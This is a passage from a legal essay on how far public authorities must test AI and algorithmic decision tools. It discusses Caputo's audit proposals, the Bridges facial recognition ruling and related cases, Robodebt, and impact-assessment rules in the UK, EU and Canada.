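"Reasonable inquiry" does not specify which documents an authority should collect. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, makes a much more specific proposal for American law. The paper notes that US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 as high-impact. American courts review an agency's decision using the administrative record, which contains the material the agency considered and the reasons it gave. When a model contributes to a decision, any reasons it had are in internal activity that people cannot yet interpret, so Caputo wants agencies to add a "Model and System Dossier" to the record. For the homelessness tool, the dossier's main entries might look like this.

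| Part of the Dossier | What the council might record |
|---|---|
| Role in the decision | Whether officers see the score before or after reading the file, and how often they depart from it |
| Data | Which years the old findings come from, and which legal test officers were applying |
| Performance | Wrong refusals and wrong acceptances, with separate figures for groups such as people with mental illness |
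| Stress tests | What happens with missing medical records or unusual combinations of problems |
| Monitoring | Which changes in results will prompt a review |
| Change log | Each retraining or change of data, with the reason |
| Responsibility | Who owns the system, and who may authorise changes |
| Supplier limits | What the supplier will not disclose, and why |

Caputo would also require a record of what anyone can reconstruct about the reasoning behind individual outputs. The file would be longer when the stakes are higher. A system that recommends refusing disability benefits needs extensive documentation, unlike one that sorts incoming post.

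His second proposal deals with updates. If a supplier retrains a model and it starts recommending refusal far more often, the agency has in effect changed the rule it applies without announcing it. Caputo would require the agency to respond to such a "material" change by updating the Dossier, giving public notice and explaining the expected effects. A change could be material because it alters the overall results, the factors that drive them or the effect on particular groups, or because the supplier has replaced the underlying design. A change in who is approved would count even if the approval rate stayed at 30%. Minor adjustments would only go in the log, because otherwise no agency could keep its software up to date.

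Under the third proposal, "deference to audit", courts would presume that the technical side of an agency's decision was reasonable if the agency had tested and monitored its system to a defined standard and obtained independent verification. Challengers could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as bias that the tests missed, but not by simply asserting that AI is untrustworthy. Courts would be more sceptical of agencies that skipped the audit. English courts, by contrast, defer to an authority from the start.

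The scheme needs competent auditors with the right standards. Caputo accepts that an agency's own auditors may share its blind spots, and would combine them with outside government auditors and central review of the most important systems. This would require investment in technical staff. An audit could also check the wrong thing. For example, an auditor might confirm that the homelessness tool agrees with past officers 95% of the time without noticing that those officers were applying a discarded legal test. Spotting that mistake takes no statistical skill. Judges are well placed to see that a tool's target differs from the test in the statute, even if they may be badly placed to assess error rates.

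### Whose knowledge counts

A housing officer with forty files to get through cannot evaluate a machine learning model. It would be pointless for the law to require this, and the Housing Act does not. The duty to house arises when "the local housing authority" is satisfied of certain things, and the authority includes its analysts, lawyers and procurement staff as well as the officer. In *Clarke*, the judge, Monty, took a similarly broad view of general knowledge. The applicant's solicitor produced reports, which nobody had shown the council at the time, about the particular risks that gay people and black people face in connection with homelessness. Monty said he would have expected a local authority to know about such risks already. On that approach, a council could test a tool once, centrally, and rely on the results in thousands of decisions.

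The officer still needs some of that knowledge. Sales says courts should look at what the human decision-maker considered, and that officials must be ready to consider relevant factors the algorithm was not trained on. A note saying that the tool tends to underrate people who have never been in hospital, and that officers should read the GP's evidence before looking at the score, would help them do this much more than a sixty-page validation report. If the analysts knew of the weakness but never told the officers, the council would have made the inquiry, but its officers would still be making decisions without knowing about the weakness.

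Large digital systems make such failures more likely. In *Data Entry and Decision Chains*, Adelmant and Raso (2025) found that decisions in Universal Credit, the main British working-age benefit, pass along extended chains of people, each responsible for a component such as entering or interpreting data. With a bought-in tool, the procurement team may assume that the supplier tested for bias, while the officer assumes that the procurement team checked. Caputo's requirement to name an owner for each system is a modest but sensible answer to this problem.

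It is also possible that the supplier knows better. According to the announcement of a talk by Butler at CIPIL, a Cambridge University research centre for information law, officials might sometimes appropriately defer to developers' expertise. Deference seems right on questions such as whether the code runs as designed, but is less convincing on whether the output fits section 189, which the supplier may never have read.

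In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights complains that powerful developers can pass liability on to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are not best placed to identify risks. This is a good argument for putting legal duties on developers, but a weaker one for excusing public authorities, which remain answerable for their own decisions. Caputo takes a stricter position on trade secrecy, arguing that courts could examine confidential material under restrictions on who may see it, and that a system too secret for anyone to evaluate should not be making decisions that affect people's rights.

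### Paperwork and the human alternative

A demanding duty could produce a lot of documents and little insight. Caputo knows this, and he spends much of his article criticizing procedure. The US Environmental Protection Agency recently took three years to change one number in its standard for fine particle pollution, processing 700,000 comments and publishing a 200-page introduction to the rule. Caputo replies that an agency can reuse a good audit across many decisions and automate parts of it, so the cost of oversight should grow more slowly than the work it covers. He accepts that this is a prediction. If auditing costs rise in step with the complexity of the models, he writes, the Dossier becomes "another sediment layer" and the proposal fails.

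English councils that buy the same product could share the cost of one set of reliability tests, although each would have to check how the product works with its own applicants and working practices. If the duty were too heavy, councils might give up tools that help people. Sales points out that automation can speed up decisions and apply rules more consistently. A slow manual process also harms applicants who are waiting for somewhere to live. Huq's sliding scale reduces the risk that councils will give up useful tools, as long as they can tell where on the scale they are. A legal department that fears litigation could demand the full set of tests for every minor tool.

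The hardest objection to answer is that authorities seldom test their own officials like this, so it looks unfair to require error rates for software but not for the people it assists. Williams notes that people decide on hunches, hold prejudices they may not recognise and behave inconsistently. Williams also cites research on judges whose moods varied with their football team's results. Caputo adds that people often cannot say accurately why they reached a conclusion, so an official's written reasons may not be the real ones.

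There are reasons to treat officers and the tool differently. One officer's bad habit affects only that officer's files, whereas a mistake in an algorithm can, as Sales says, spread rapidly and widely. An officer can listen to an applicant and respond to something unexpected. Software is also easier to test, because a council can run the same thousand files through it repeatedly, changing one detail at a time. But these differences don't justify comparing the tool with a perfect official. A fairer comparison would give the same files to officers working alone and to officers using the tool, and have experienced reviewers check both sets of decisions against the *Hotak* test. The council would learn how often its officers wrongly refuse people without the tool. If the tool reduced wrongful refusals despite its errors, that would be a good reason to use it.

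## Court rulings on public bodies that relied on automated tools

Public bodies in several countries have lost court cases because they knew too little about the tools they were using. Most of these rulings rest on a statute or a constitutional right rather than the common-law duty of inquiry that Huq wants to extend to AI, but they still indicate what judges expect an authority to find out. The most detailed English example is the Court of Appeal's ruling on live facial recognition in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020).

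### The South Wales trial

South Wales Police led the national trials of facial recognition. At about 50 public events between May 2017 and April 2019, it mounted cameras on vehicles or poles and filmed everyone who came within range. NeoFace Watch, a program licensed from NEC, turned each face into a set of measurements and compared them with those of 400 to 800 people on a watchlist. Each comparison produced a similarity score, and a score above a set threshold triggered an alert. An officer then looked at the two photographs, and nearby colleagues approached the person only if the officer thought the photographs matched.

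The manufacturer generally suggests a threshold, but the police can change it. Lowering it causes more false alarms, and raising it causes more missed matches. The cameras may have scanned around 500,000 faces in 2017 and 2018, and the police had no interest in the vast majority of these people.

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, said he had twice been within range of South Wales Police's live facial recognition cameras, in a shopping street in December 2017 and at a defence exhibition the following March. He lost his case in the High Court but won on three of his five grounds on appeal. First, the interference with privacy was not "in accordance with the law", because the force's rules left officers too much freedom to decide who went on a watchlist and where the cameras went. Second, the force's data protection assessment was defective as a result. Third, the force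 had never found out whether the software was biased.

### What the equality duty required

The public sector equality duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, requires public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and promote equality of opportunity. It grew out of the 1999 inquiry into the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager, which found institutional racism in the police. Parliament wanted authorities to look for unequal effects in advance, instead of waiting for someone to prove wrongdoing.

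An authority can comply with the duty and still adopt a policy that affects some groups more than others. Once it has properly considered those effects, it decides how much weight to give them. But it must consider them rigorously before adopting the policy and continue to do so afterwards, and it cannot delegate the task. It must also acquire any relevant material it lacks. The judges acknowledged that the duty does not "require the impossible", but the force had to take reasonable steps to find out how its plans might affect people of different races and sexes.

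South Wales Police wrote an equality impact assessment in April 2017, as its trial of the software began. The force identified no concerns in it and never wrote another. The High Court thought this was enough, because the force had no specific reason at the time to suspect that the software worked less well for some groups. The court was also reassured that an officer checked every match and that the police had reviewed past alerts.

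The Court of Appeal held that the officer's check did not satisfy the equality duty, because the duty concerns how an authority makes its decisions and the check happened later, on the street. People also misidentify faces, which is why judges in criminal trials have to warn juries about identification evidence, particularly when the witness had never seen the person before. Most importantly, the check did not address Bridges's complaint that the force had not obtained information about possible bias.

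A police constable, Dominic Edgell, carried out the review of past alerts. He looked at 290 alerts from about a year of deployments, of which 82 were correct and 208 were false. He classed 98% of the people in the correct alerts and 98.5% of those in the false alerts as "white north European", and concluded that he had seen no bias.

The judges pointed out that Edgell had counted only the people who triggered an alert. To compare error rates between groups, he also needed to know how many people from each group had walked past the cameras. About three of the 208 false alerts involved people outside Edgell's white category. If such people made up 1.5% of the crowd, the software misidentified both groups at about the same rate. If they made up 0.5%, their error rate was about three times the rate for white people. If they made up 5%, it was less than a third of the rate for white people. Even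 with the right crowd figures, three cases would have been too few for a reliable comparison.

In Edgell's figures, 82% of alerts for women were false, compared with 66% for men. Many of the women's false alerts involved two people with unusually generic features, whom the supplier calls "lambs". The gap might also exist only because fewer wanted women attended these events, which would make false alerts a larger share of the total, but nobody could tell from the figures whether this was the case.

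To protect people's privacy, the system deleted the data of anyone who did not trigger an alert, so the force could not have counted the crowd by race or sex. The judges accepted this, but said the software might still have a built-in bias "which needs to be tested". They added that Edgell was not an expert on the technology.

### The supplier's secret

Bridges's expert was Anil Jain, a professor of computer science at Michigan State University. He explained that facial recognition software learns from a collection of photographs, and that an imbalance in the collection can lead it to make more mistakes about some groups. He could not say whether NeoFace Watch had this problem because he had no access to its training data. The police did not know what was in the data either, so in his view they could not assess the risk.

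Paul Roberts, a manager at an NEC subsidiary, replied that the training photographs contained roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities. He said that the precise make-up, scale and sources of the data were commercially sensitive and that the company could not release them. Jain answered that such general assurances were not enough to show that the software was unbiased.

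The judges declined to choose between the two experts, because that is not a court's job in judicial review. Whichever expert was right, South Wales Police had never tried to establish, through its own checks or an independent one, whether the software was free of unacceptable bias. The force obtained Roberts's statement only in November 2018, about 18 months into its trial of the software, to answer the lawsuit. The judges thought NEC's secrecy might be understandable, but it did not enable the police to meet a duty that was theirs alone.

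Jain thought the training data had to be evaluated, but the court's wording leaves room for other methods, so a force need not see the data. It could run photographs of known people through the software and compare the error rates for each group, or pay an independent laboratory to do so. That would arguably be better evidence, since software trained on a balanced set of photographs can still make more errors about some groups. A supplier that refuses to reveal its data may still allow such a test, but a buyer would be wise to settle this before signing the contract.

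### Why it was enough that the force had not asked

The Court of Appeal accepted that there was no evidence that this software was biased, which the High Court had counted in the force's favour. But the Court of Appeal thought that approach put "the cart before the horse", because the duty exists to stop authorities from inadvertently overlooking information they should consider. If claimants had to prove bias first, an authority would be safest if it never tested anything, since claimants would then have no evidence to find.

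The fact that the police were only trialling the technology did not help their case either. The judges thought it might be even more important to collect information before or during a trial. They found that the force had not done all it reasonably could, and hoped that every force planning to use this "novel and controversial" technology would want to make sure it had done everything it reasonably could.

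The force might well have won under the ordinary duty of inquiry. It could have argued that a reasonable police force, with no sign of bias and an officer checking each match, might have thought it knew enough. The High Court reasoned similarly about the equality duty. The Court of Appeal left much less room for this argument because it considered for itself whether the force had taken reasonable steps to find out.

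The duty is also narrower than the common-law one because it concerns effects on people with legally protected characteristics, such as race, sex, age and disability. A tool that was wrong half the time for everybody would not obviously breach it. A claimant challenging that kind of failure would need to rely on the duty of inquiry or a statute about accuracy.

The equality duty applies to a council's risk scores as much as to police cameras. Cherwell could not comply just by listing the protected characteristics in its model, because *Bridges* would require it to investigate how the results affect different groups.

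Bridges obtained a declaration that the force had broken the law, in wording the police had proposed. Both sides agreed that he needed no other remedy. The court did not ban the cameras or order the force to carry out a particular test, so the police could use the technology again once they had corrected the failings the court had found.

### The Metropolitan Police case

Holgate and Farbey (2026), in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, dismissed a challenge to the live facial recognition policy of London's Metropolitan Police. They did not decide whether the force had checked its software well enough, because the claimants had not asked them to.

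In February 2024, near London Bridge, the system matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to his brother, who was on the watchlist for allegedly breaching bail after being accused of seriously injuring Thompson. Officers doubted they had the right man, but they questioned Thompson and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. A photo of his passport on his phone confirmed his identity. The stop lasted more than 20 minutes, according to Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight support the appeal*, an account from the claimants' side.

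Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, sued in May 2024. The police reviewed their policy and published a new one that September. The police later paid Thompson a settlement, and the claimants switched their challenge from the old policy to the new one, so no court decided whether the police had acted lawfully when they stopped him.

The claimants relied on the rights to privacy, free expression and free assembly in the European Convention on Human Rights. They argued only that the new policy gave officers so much choice about where to use the cameras that decisions could be arbitrary. They did not argue that the scanning was unjustified or disproportionate.

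The judges found that the policy set enough limits. It allows the cameras in crime hotspots, which must be in the top quarter of their police district for crime or growth in crime; in areas where missing people are likely to be; at major public events and infrastructure that need protection; and at places where specific intelligence suggests a wanted person will be. The policy also lists the kinds of people who may go on each watchlist, and an authorising officer must refuse any disproportionate deployment. Holgate and Farbey called this "a long way from *Bridges*", where there had been no criteria for choosing locations.

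The claimants had also offered calculations by Martin Utley, a professor of operational research. He first estimated that the police could put cameras in or near crime hotspots across 85% of London, and later reduced this to 62%. The police said that the usable parts of hotspots covered only 7.6%. The judges refused to admit Utley's reports because a policy can cover a large area without being arbitrary. They also repeated earlier guidance that judicial review rarely needs expert evidence. That could make it harder to show that an authority's software tests were flawed, although an econometrician's evidence did decide the 2018 legal aid case.

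The judges accepted that a policy with discriminatory effects could fail the Convention's test of lawfulness. But the claimants' barrister had "no more than faintly asserted" the risk of discrimination, and his point was about the choice of locations, which he said might be disproportionately in areas where ethnic minorities live. The judges also recorded that nobody had raised the public sector equality duty. *Bridges* therefore remains the leading ruling on what the police must find out about bias.

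The Metropolitan Police had done more checking than South Wales Police. In 2023 it commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, to test its software. A senior official told the court that the study had found no statistically significant differences in accuracy by race or sex. Nobody referred the judges to the text of the report, and the claimants did not dispute the official's description or the method. The judges also had figures from live use. In 2024, 2.1% of alerts up to 10 September were false, and there were no false alerts among the 453 in the rest of the year. There were 12 false alerts between January and 10 October 2025.

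A claim under the equality duty might have led the court to look harder at this evidence. The laboratory's false alarm rate, given in the judgment, was several times higher for a watchlist of 10,000 people than for one of 1,000. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, a public watchdog that intervened in the case, showed that the lists in use between September 2024 and May 2025 averaged 15,537 people. The police had meanwhile raised the alert threshold, which reduces false alarms. A court could have asked how the longer lists and the higher threshold affected error rates for different groups, and whether the force had checked.

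William Page, a law lecturer writing for the media law blog Inforrm, considers the thin argument on discrimination a missed opportunity. He notes that the ruling also leaves open whether the scanning is necessary, whether the police may reuse a watchlist in different places, and how the policy would apply to permanent cameras. The judges refused to speculate about permanent systems, although the police had recently installed one in Croydon. In June, *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition* (Foot, 2026) reported that the force planned to put dozens of fixed cameras in central London by the end of the year.

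Tech Policy Press' *Britain's facial recognition boom runs on police policy, not statute* contrasts the judges' refusal to consider hypotheticals with the broader approach in *Bridges*. It slightly overstates the contrast, since the Court of Appeal in *Bridges* also declined to rule on possible future uses. The main difference between the cases is that Bridges brought a wider claim.

Carlo said on the day of the judgment that she and Thompson planned to appeal, according to Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy*. In May, Page said that Thompson still intended to appeal.

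### Prison risk scores in Canada

Two years before *Bridges*, the Supreme Court of Canada reached a similar result in *Ewert v Canada* (2018). Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving two life sentences, challenged five tools that the federal prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. The tools were psychological and statistical scoring instruments, much simpler than modern AI. Their developers had tested them mainly on non-Indigenous people, and Ewert argued that nobody had shown they worked for prisoners like him.

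Canadian law requires the prison service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about an offender is as accurate, up to date and complete as possible. The service argued that this duty covered basic facts on a prisoner's file but not the results of a test. The majority of the judges disagreed. The service had known about concerns over these tools since 2000 and had kept using them without doing research to confirm or dispel those concerns.

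A lower court had ruled against Ewert because he had not proved that the tools gave false results, but the Supreme Court held that he did not need to. At a minimum, the prison service had to research whether the tools were less accurate for Indigenous prisoners. Depending on the results, it might then have to stop using them for those prisoners, or only change how it used them. The court declared that the service had breached its statutory duty.

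Ewert's constitutional claims failed, however, because they required evidence of what the tools had actually done to Indigenous prisoners, and the trial had not produced enough of it. The same lack of research that had won him the statutory claim contributed to this loss.

The Canadian statute is closer than the equality duty to the inquiry Huq has in mind, because it concerns accuracy in general. It is also unusually explicit, but two of the nine judges still thought it required only accurate record-keeping and did not cover the tools' validity.

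### Benefits and jobs decided by formula

Australia's Robodebt scheme failed because officials did not ask the right legal question. A person's benefit entitlement depended on their income in each fortnight. From 2015 the government compared benefit records with annual income figures from the tax office. If someone did not supply payslips to explain a discrepancy, the system divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight.

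Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in six months of work and properly claimed benefits in the other six. The scheme would treat her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, including those when she had no job, and might then demand that she repay the benefits. That average was not evidence of her actual income in each fortnight, on which her entitlement legally depended. Testing the software for arithmetical errors would not have revealed the problem, because the division was correct.

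Deanna Amato challenged a debt that the government had partly recovered by taking her tax refund. In November 2019 the government conceded, and the Federal Court declared by consent that there had been no material capable of supporting the conclusion that she owed the money. When the court approved a class action settlement in 2021, the judge said that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The government refunded what it had collected and paid A$112 million in compensation. The department had gone ahead even though, as a royal commission reported in 2023, government lawyers had advised as early as 2014 that this use of averaging would be unlawful without new legislation.

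A South African ruling of January 2025 involved a similar confusion about income. The Social Relief of Distress grant, which the government introduced during the pandemic, then paid 370 rand a month to people with almost no other means. People had to apply online, and an automated system checked their details against other official databases and looked for deposits in their bank accounts. A loan from a relative could count as income and disqualify them. Applicants who appealed could not submit new evidence that the system was wrong.

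The High Court in Pretoria held that these rules violated the constitutional right to social assistance and declared them invalid. An online-only process shut out some of the poorest people, and the database and bank checks could reject applicants who qualified. The government's appeal is pending, so the ruling may be overturned.

In the United States, courts have asked whether the people affected can find and correct a mistake. The Constitution bars the government from depriving someone of property without due process, and property can include a secure job or a welfare benefit. In *K.W. v Armstrong* (2016), Idaho had used a formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. A federal judge found that the state had discarded most of its records as faulty or incomplete, built the formula from the rest, and produced unreliable budgets. People who lost money also received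 too little explanation to contest the decision. The judge ordered the state to correct the formula and test it regularly, a more practical remedy than the declarations in *Bridges* and *Ewert*.

*Houston Federation of Teachers* (2017) was about software that rated teachers by their pupils' test progress. The Houston school district used the ratings in deciding whom to dismiss but did not verify them. The supplier, SAS, treated its method as a trade secret, and an expert for the teachers could not reproduce the scores. The judge held that the teachers had no meaningful way to make sure that their scores were right, and allowed their due-process claim to go to trial. He said that if the secrecy was incompatible with due process, the district should drop the policy, and SAS would not have to reveal its method. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they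 could not verify.

The Houston judge rejected a separate argument that the ratings were too inaccurate to be rational. He said the Constitution lets governments use blunt tools that may bring only marginal results. The teachers succeeded on the argument that nobody could check the scores, and they never had to prove how often the scores were wrong. English claimants who argue that a tool is too inaccurate face much the same difficulty under the rationality standard.

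### How far the case law reaches

The cases differ in how much the public body had checked, and in which law made the gap matter.

| Case | What the body had checked | Legal basis | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bridges* | Past alerts only, with no test for bias | Equality duty; privacy and data protection | Declaration |
| *Thompson and Carlo* | Independent laboratory test, not challenged in court | Convention rights only | Claim dismissed |
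| *Ewert* | No research on Indigenous prisoners | Statutory duty of accuracy | Declaration |
| Robodebt (*Amato*) | Legal advice, which officials did not follow | No evidence for the debt under the statute | Debt invalid; later refunds and compensation |
| South African grant | Databases and bank deposits, with no new evidence on appeal | Right to social assistance | Rules declared invalid; appeal pending |
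| *K.W.* | A formula built from poor data | Due process | Order to correct and test the formula |
| *Houston* | Scores not verified | Due process | Claim allowed to go to trial, then settled |

None of the successful claims rested on the *Tameside* duty. The rulings show that a failure to test a tool is not too technical for judges to identify and treat as unlawful, but they don't establish that an English judge would do so without a statute such as the Equality Act. A council could reasonably argue that Parliament and other legislatures impose special duties to investigate because the *Tameside* duty is weaker.

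The cases are also a poor guide to how public bodies usually behave, because courts rule on only some of the tools in use. Bridges and Carlo knew about the cameras they objected to, which police are supposed to advertise with signs. Someone whose benefit claim is delayed may never learn that software scored it, so a tool may go unchallenged because it is hidden, not only because it is accurate. Other disputes end in a payment before a judge rules, as Thompson's complaint about his own treatment did.

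In September 2025, after a long legal fight, Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to give Civio, a transparency group, access to the source code of BOSCO, a program the government uses to decide who qualifies for discounted electricity. Civio had asked for the code after finding signs that the program was denying the discount to people who were entitled to it. The government had refused, citing security and intellectual property, and lower courts had agreed.

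The tools in all these cases matched faces, calculated scores or applied a formula. Generative AI, which officials may use to summarise a file or draft a decision, fails in other ways. A summary can leave out an important medical letter or mention a conviction that does not exist, and the official may have no score or threshold to question. *Bridges* would still require a British authority to find out whether such mistakes affect some groups more than others, but the authority would need a different kind of test from the one South Wales Police failed to carry out.

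## What legislation and government rules require before use

In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police should have investigated whether its software was biased, but it left the force to decide how. Legislation could settle such questions in advance by stating who must test a tool, what they must test for, and by what point, but it seldom does. Most British and European rules call for an impact assessment, in which the deployer sets out in writing, before use, whom a system may harm and how to prevent that harm. Canada and the United States also require testing, but their rules bind only federal bodies, which largely oversee their own compliance.

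| Rule | Who must act | What they must do before use | Who sees the result | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22C | Organisations making solely automated decisions with serious effects | Set up safeguards for the people affected | Those people, case by case | Action by the ICO or a court claim |
| UK data protection impact assessment | Organisations whose use of personal data is likely to be high-risk | Assess the risks in writing | The ICO, if a high risk remains | Action by the ICO or a court claim |
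| EU AI Act, developers | Developers of high-risk systems | Test against metrics set beforehand | Regulators; deployers get the main results | Fines or removal from the market |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies and some private ones | Assess the impact on fundamental rights | The national regulator; the public sees a summary in many cases | Action by the national regulator |
| Canadian directive | Federal departments | Assess impact, plan bias tests and, for riskier systems, get a peer review | The public | Internal government measures |
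| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies with high-impact uses | Test the tool and assess its impact | Mainly the agency itself | The agency must stop using the tool, unless it has a waiver |

### Safeguards for automated decisions in the UK

Articles 22A to 22C of the UK GDPR came fully into force on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to decisions made before that date. The old law prohibited most solely automated decisions with serious effects. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the new law as more permissive and built around safeguards.

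The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* covers "significant" decisions, which have a legal effect on someone or affect them to a similar degree. If no person is meaningfully involved in making one, the organisation must give the affected person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

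These safeguards help people one at a time, mostly after the decision has been made. Someone whose benefit claim the software wrongly refused can ask an official to review the decision, but the articles do not require the organisation to have measured how often the software is wrong. If enough people challenge decisions successfully, that might expose a bad tool.

A larger gap is that the safeguards do not cover AI-assisted decisions, so an organisation can avoid the safeguards by adding a competent reviewer. That would be reasonable if reviewers reliably caught the software's mistakes, but the articles do not require anyone to check whether they do.

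With Parliament's approval, ministers can add safeguards, which could include testing, and can specify when a person's involvement does not count as meaningful. For instance, they could specify that an official who sees only a score is not meaningfully involved. But they cannot use these powers to impose the safeguards on every decision that AI influences.

The police have more latitude. Their rules cover only decisions with adverse effects, and a force can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation. If it does, someone must meaningfully reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

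### Impact assessments and transparency records

Article 35 of the UK GDPR requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to pose a high risk to people. Extensive profiling that feeds into decisions with serious effects always requires an assessment, even if an official makes the final decision. The organisation must describe what it plans to do, explain why this is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and how it will address them.

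If a high risk remains, the organisation must consult the ICO before it starts. Otherwise, the law does not generally require it to show the assessment to anyone outside. A poor assessment can still have consequences. South Wales Police lost in *Bridges* partly because its assessment was defective.

The risk of wrong decisions is hard to assess honestly without knowing how often they happen, but Article 35 prescribes no tests. A council could cite its supplier's validation exercise, rate the risk to honest claimants as low and produce a document that looks complete. Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* advises updating these assessments to cover the criteria in Articles 22A to 22C. That would make a council consider whether its reviewers are meaningfully involved, but the council could still assume the tool is accurate without checking.

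Central government also has the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for publishing what a tool does, how it influences decisions, who supplied it and what risks it carries. Government policy makes the standard compulsory for departments and some of their attached public bodies, but it is optional for councils and police forces. The standard covers tools that significantly influence decisions about the public, including tools that only assist an official. The template includes questions about performance but sets no minimum, so a department can answer them with its supplier's figures.

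The government's *AI Playbook* (2025) advises departments to have proper processes for testing and monitoring. It is guidance, and a department that ignores it faces no specific penalty. None of these British rules requires a council to run its risk-scoring software on old claims before using it on new ones.

### Testing and assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act divides the work between developer and deployer. Its strictest rules are for "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in recruitment, policing, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits. Software like Cherwell's would probably be high-risk if a council in Lyon used it. The Act can also apply to organisations outside the EU when people use a system's output in the EU, for example when a London recruiter uses AI to score applicants for a job in Paris.

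Before putting a high-risk system on the market, the developer must test it against metrics and thresholds set in advance. The developer must also examine the training data for possible bias and tell deployers how accurate the system is. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties and a voluntary code of practice.

The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its "intended purpose". The intended purpose is whatever the developer specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. A homelessness tool sold to predict officers' findings could therefore count as performing well under this definition even if its outputs addressed the wrong legal question, and the deployer would be responsible for noticing the problem.

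*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) summarises the deployer's duties under Article 26. A deployer must follow the developer's instructions, appoint competent people to oversee the system, keep logs, and make sure that its input data is relevant and representative. It must also monitor the system, tell the developer about risks and suspend use if necessary. These duties would help a deployer discover problems once the system was running, but they do not include testing it on the deployer's own cases beforehand.

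Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it will affect, the specific harms it could cause, who will oversee it and what they will do if something goes wrong. They must then report the results to the national regulator. Public bodies also enter a summary in an EU register, although the public cannot see entries about policing and migration.

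Ferrigno and colleagues consider the part about specific harms crucial. They propose a "what-if" analysis that starts from a broad use, such as law enforcement, and moves to specific ones, such as facial recognition or evaluating evidence. For each, the deployer would ask which laws the system might lead it to break and which rights it might damage. This would be a good way to decide what to test. But the method is qualitative, and Article 27 requires the deployer to consider the developer's information but not to produce its own figures. In similar cases, a deployer can rely on an impact assessment the developer already made.

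The EU AI Act sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for deployers that breach Article 26. Each EU country decides to what extent it will fine its own public authorities.

Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits and recruitment. The EU adopted the amending regulation on 8 July 2026. December 2027 is therefore the likely date for a public authority, but anyone planning around it should check the timetable in the amended Article 113.

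### Canada's impact levels and peer reviews

Since 2019, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has made a senior official in each federal department responsible for assessing a system before it goes into use.

The directive covers assisted decisions as well as automated ones. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it applies when software gives an officer a score, a recommendation or a summary of a client's information, or estimates the probability that a transaction is fraudulent. It also covers a pilot if the outputs contribute to decisions about real people. The directive would clearly cover Cherwell's software if a Canadian department used it. However, it does not bind the provinces or cities, and it excludes the Canada Revenue Agency.

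A department first completes a questionnaire, which the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* scores automatically. The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce it, worth up to 77. If the department earns at least 80% of the points for reducing risk, the tool deducts 15% from the risk score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum risk score, places the system at one of four levels, from little or no impact (Level I) to very high impact (Level IV).

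Suppose a system scores 90 risk points, or 53% of the maximum, which puts it at Level III. Good enough precautions lower its score to 76.5, or 45%, which moves it to Level II. This matters because a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

Under the instructions, a department that does not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is sensible for the questions about precautions, because the department gets no credit for a measure it cannot confirm. But on the questions about risk, a department that has never looked for a problem can score lower than one that has found it. The department must complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use, so it should have some of the missing answers by the second time. It then publishes the final results.

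The 2023 version of the directive also requires departments, before launch, to develop processes for testing the data and the model for unintended bias. This requirement is closer to what the Court of Appeal wanted in *Bridges* than anything in the British or EU rules for deployers, though it sets no maximum error rate. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed adding accuracy to the list of things to test and requiring departments to record each time an official overrode the system. The government published a revised directive in June 2025.

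An outside check is compulsory from Level II upwards. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* calls for at least one expert at Levels II and III and at least two at Level IV, normally with five years of relevant experience. The experts check the department's answers to the questionnaire and look for evidence of bias testing, but do not have to repeat the tests. The department must publish the review or a plain-language summary before the system goes into use. A reviewer could catch a department that had left awkward questions unanswered, but a department that had scored itself at Level I would have no reviewer.

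When a department uses proprietary software, the directive also requires the government to retain the right to access and test it for a specific audit, investigation or court case, and to bring in outside experts. South Wales Police either had no such right over the training data for its facial recognition software or did not use that right.

Enforcement is weaker because departments score their own systems and no independent body enforces the rules, though the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees departments, can impose internal consequences. Button's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector* acknowledges these limitations even though Button sells help with the assessments. It also gives 24 June 2026 as the deadline for older systems to comply.

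### American tests for high-impact uses

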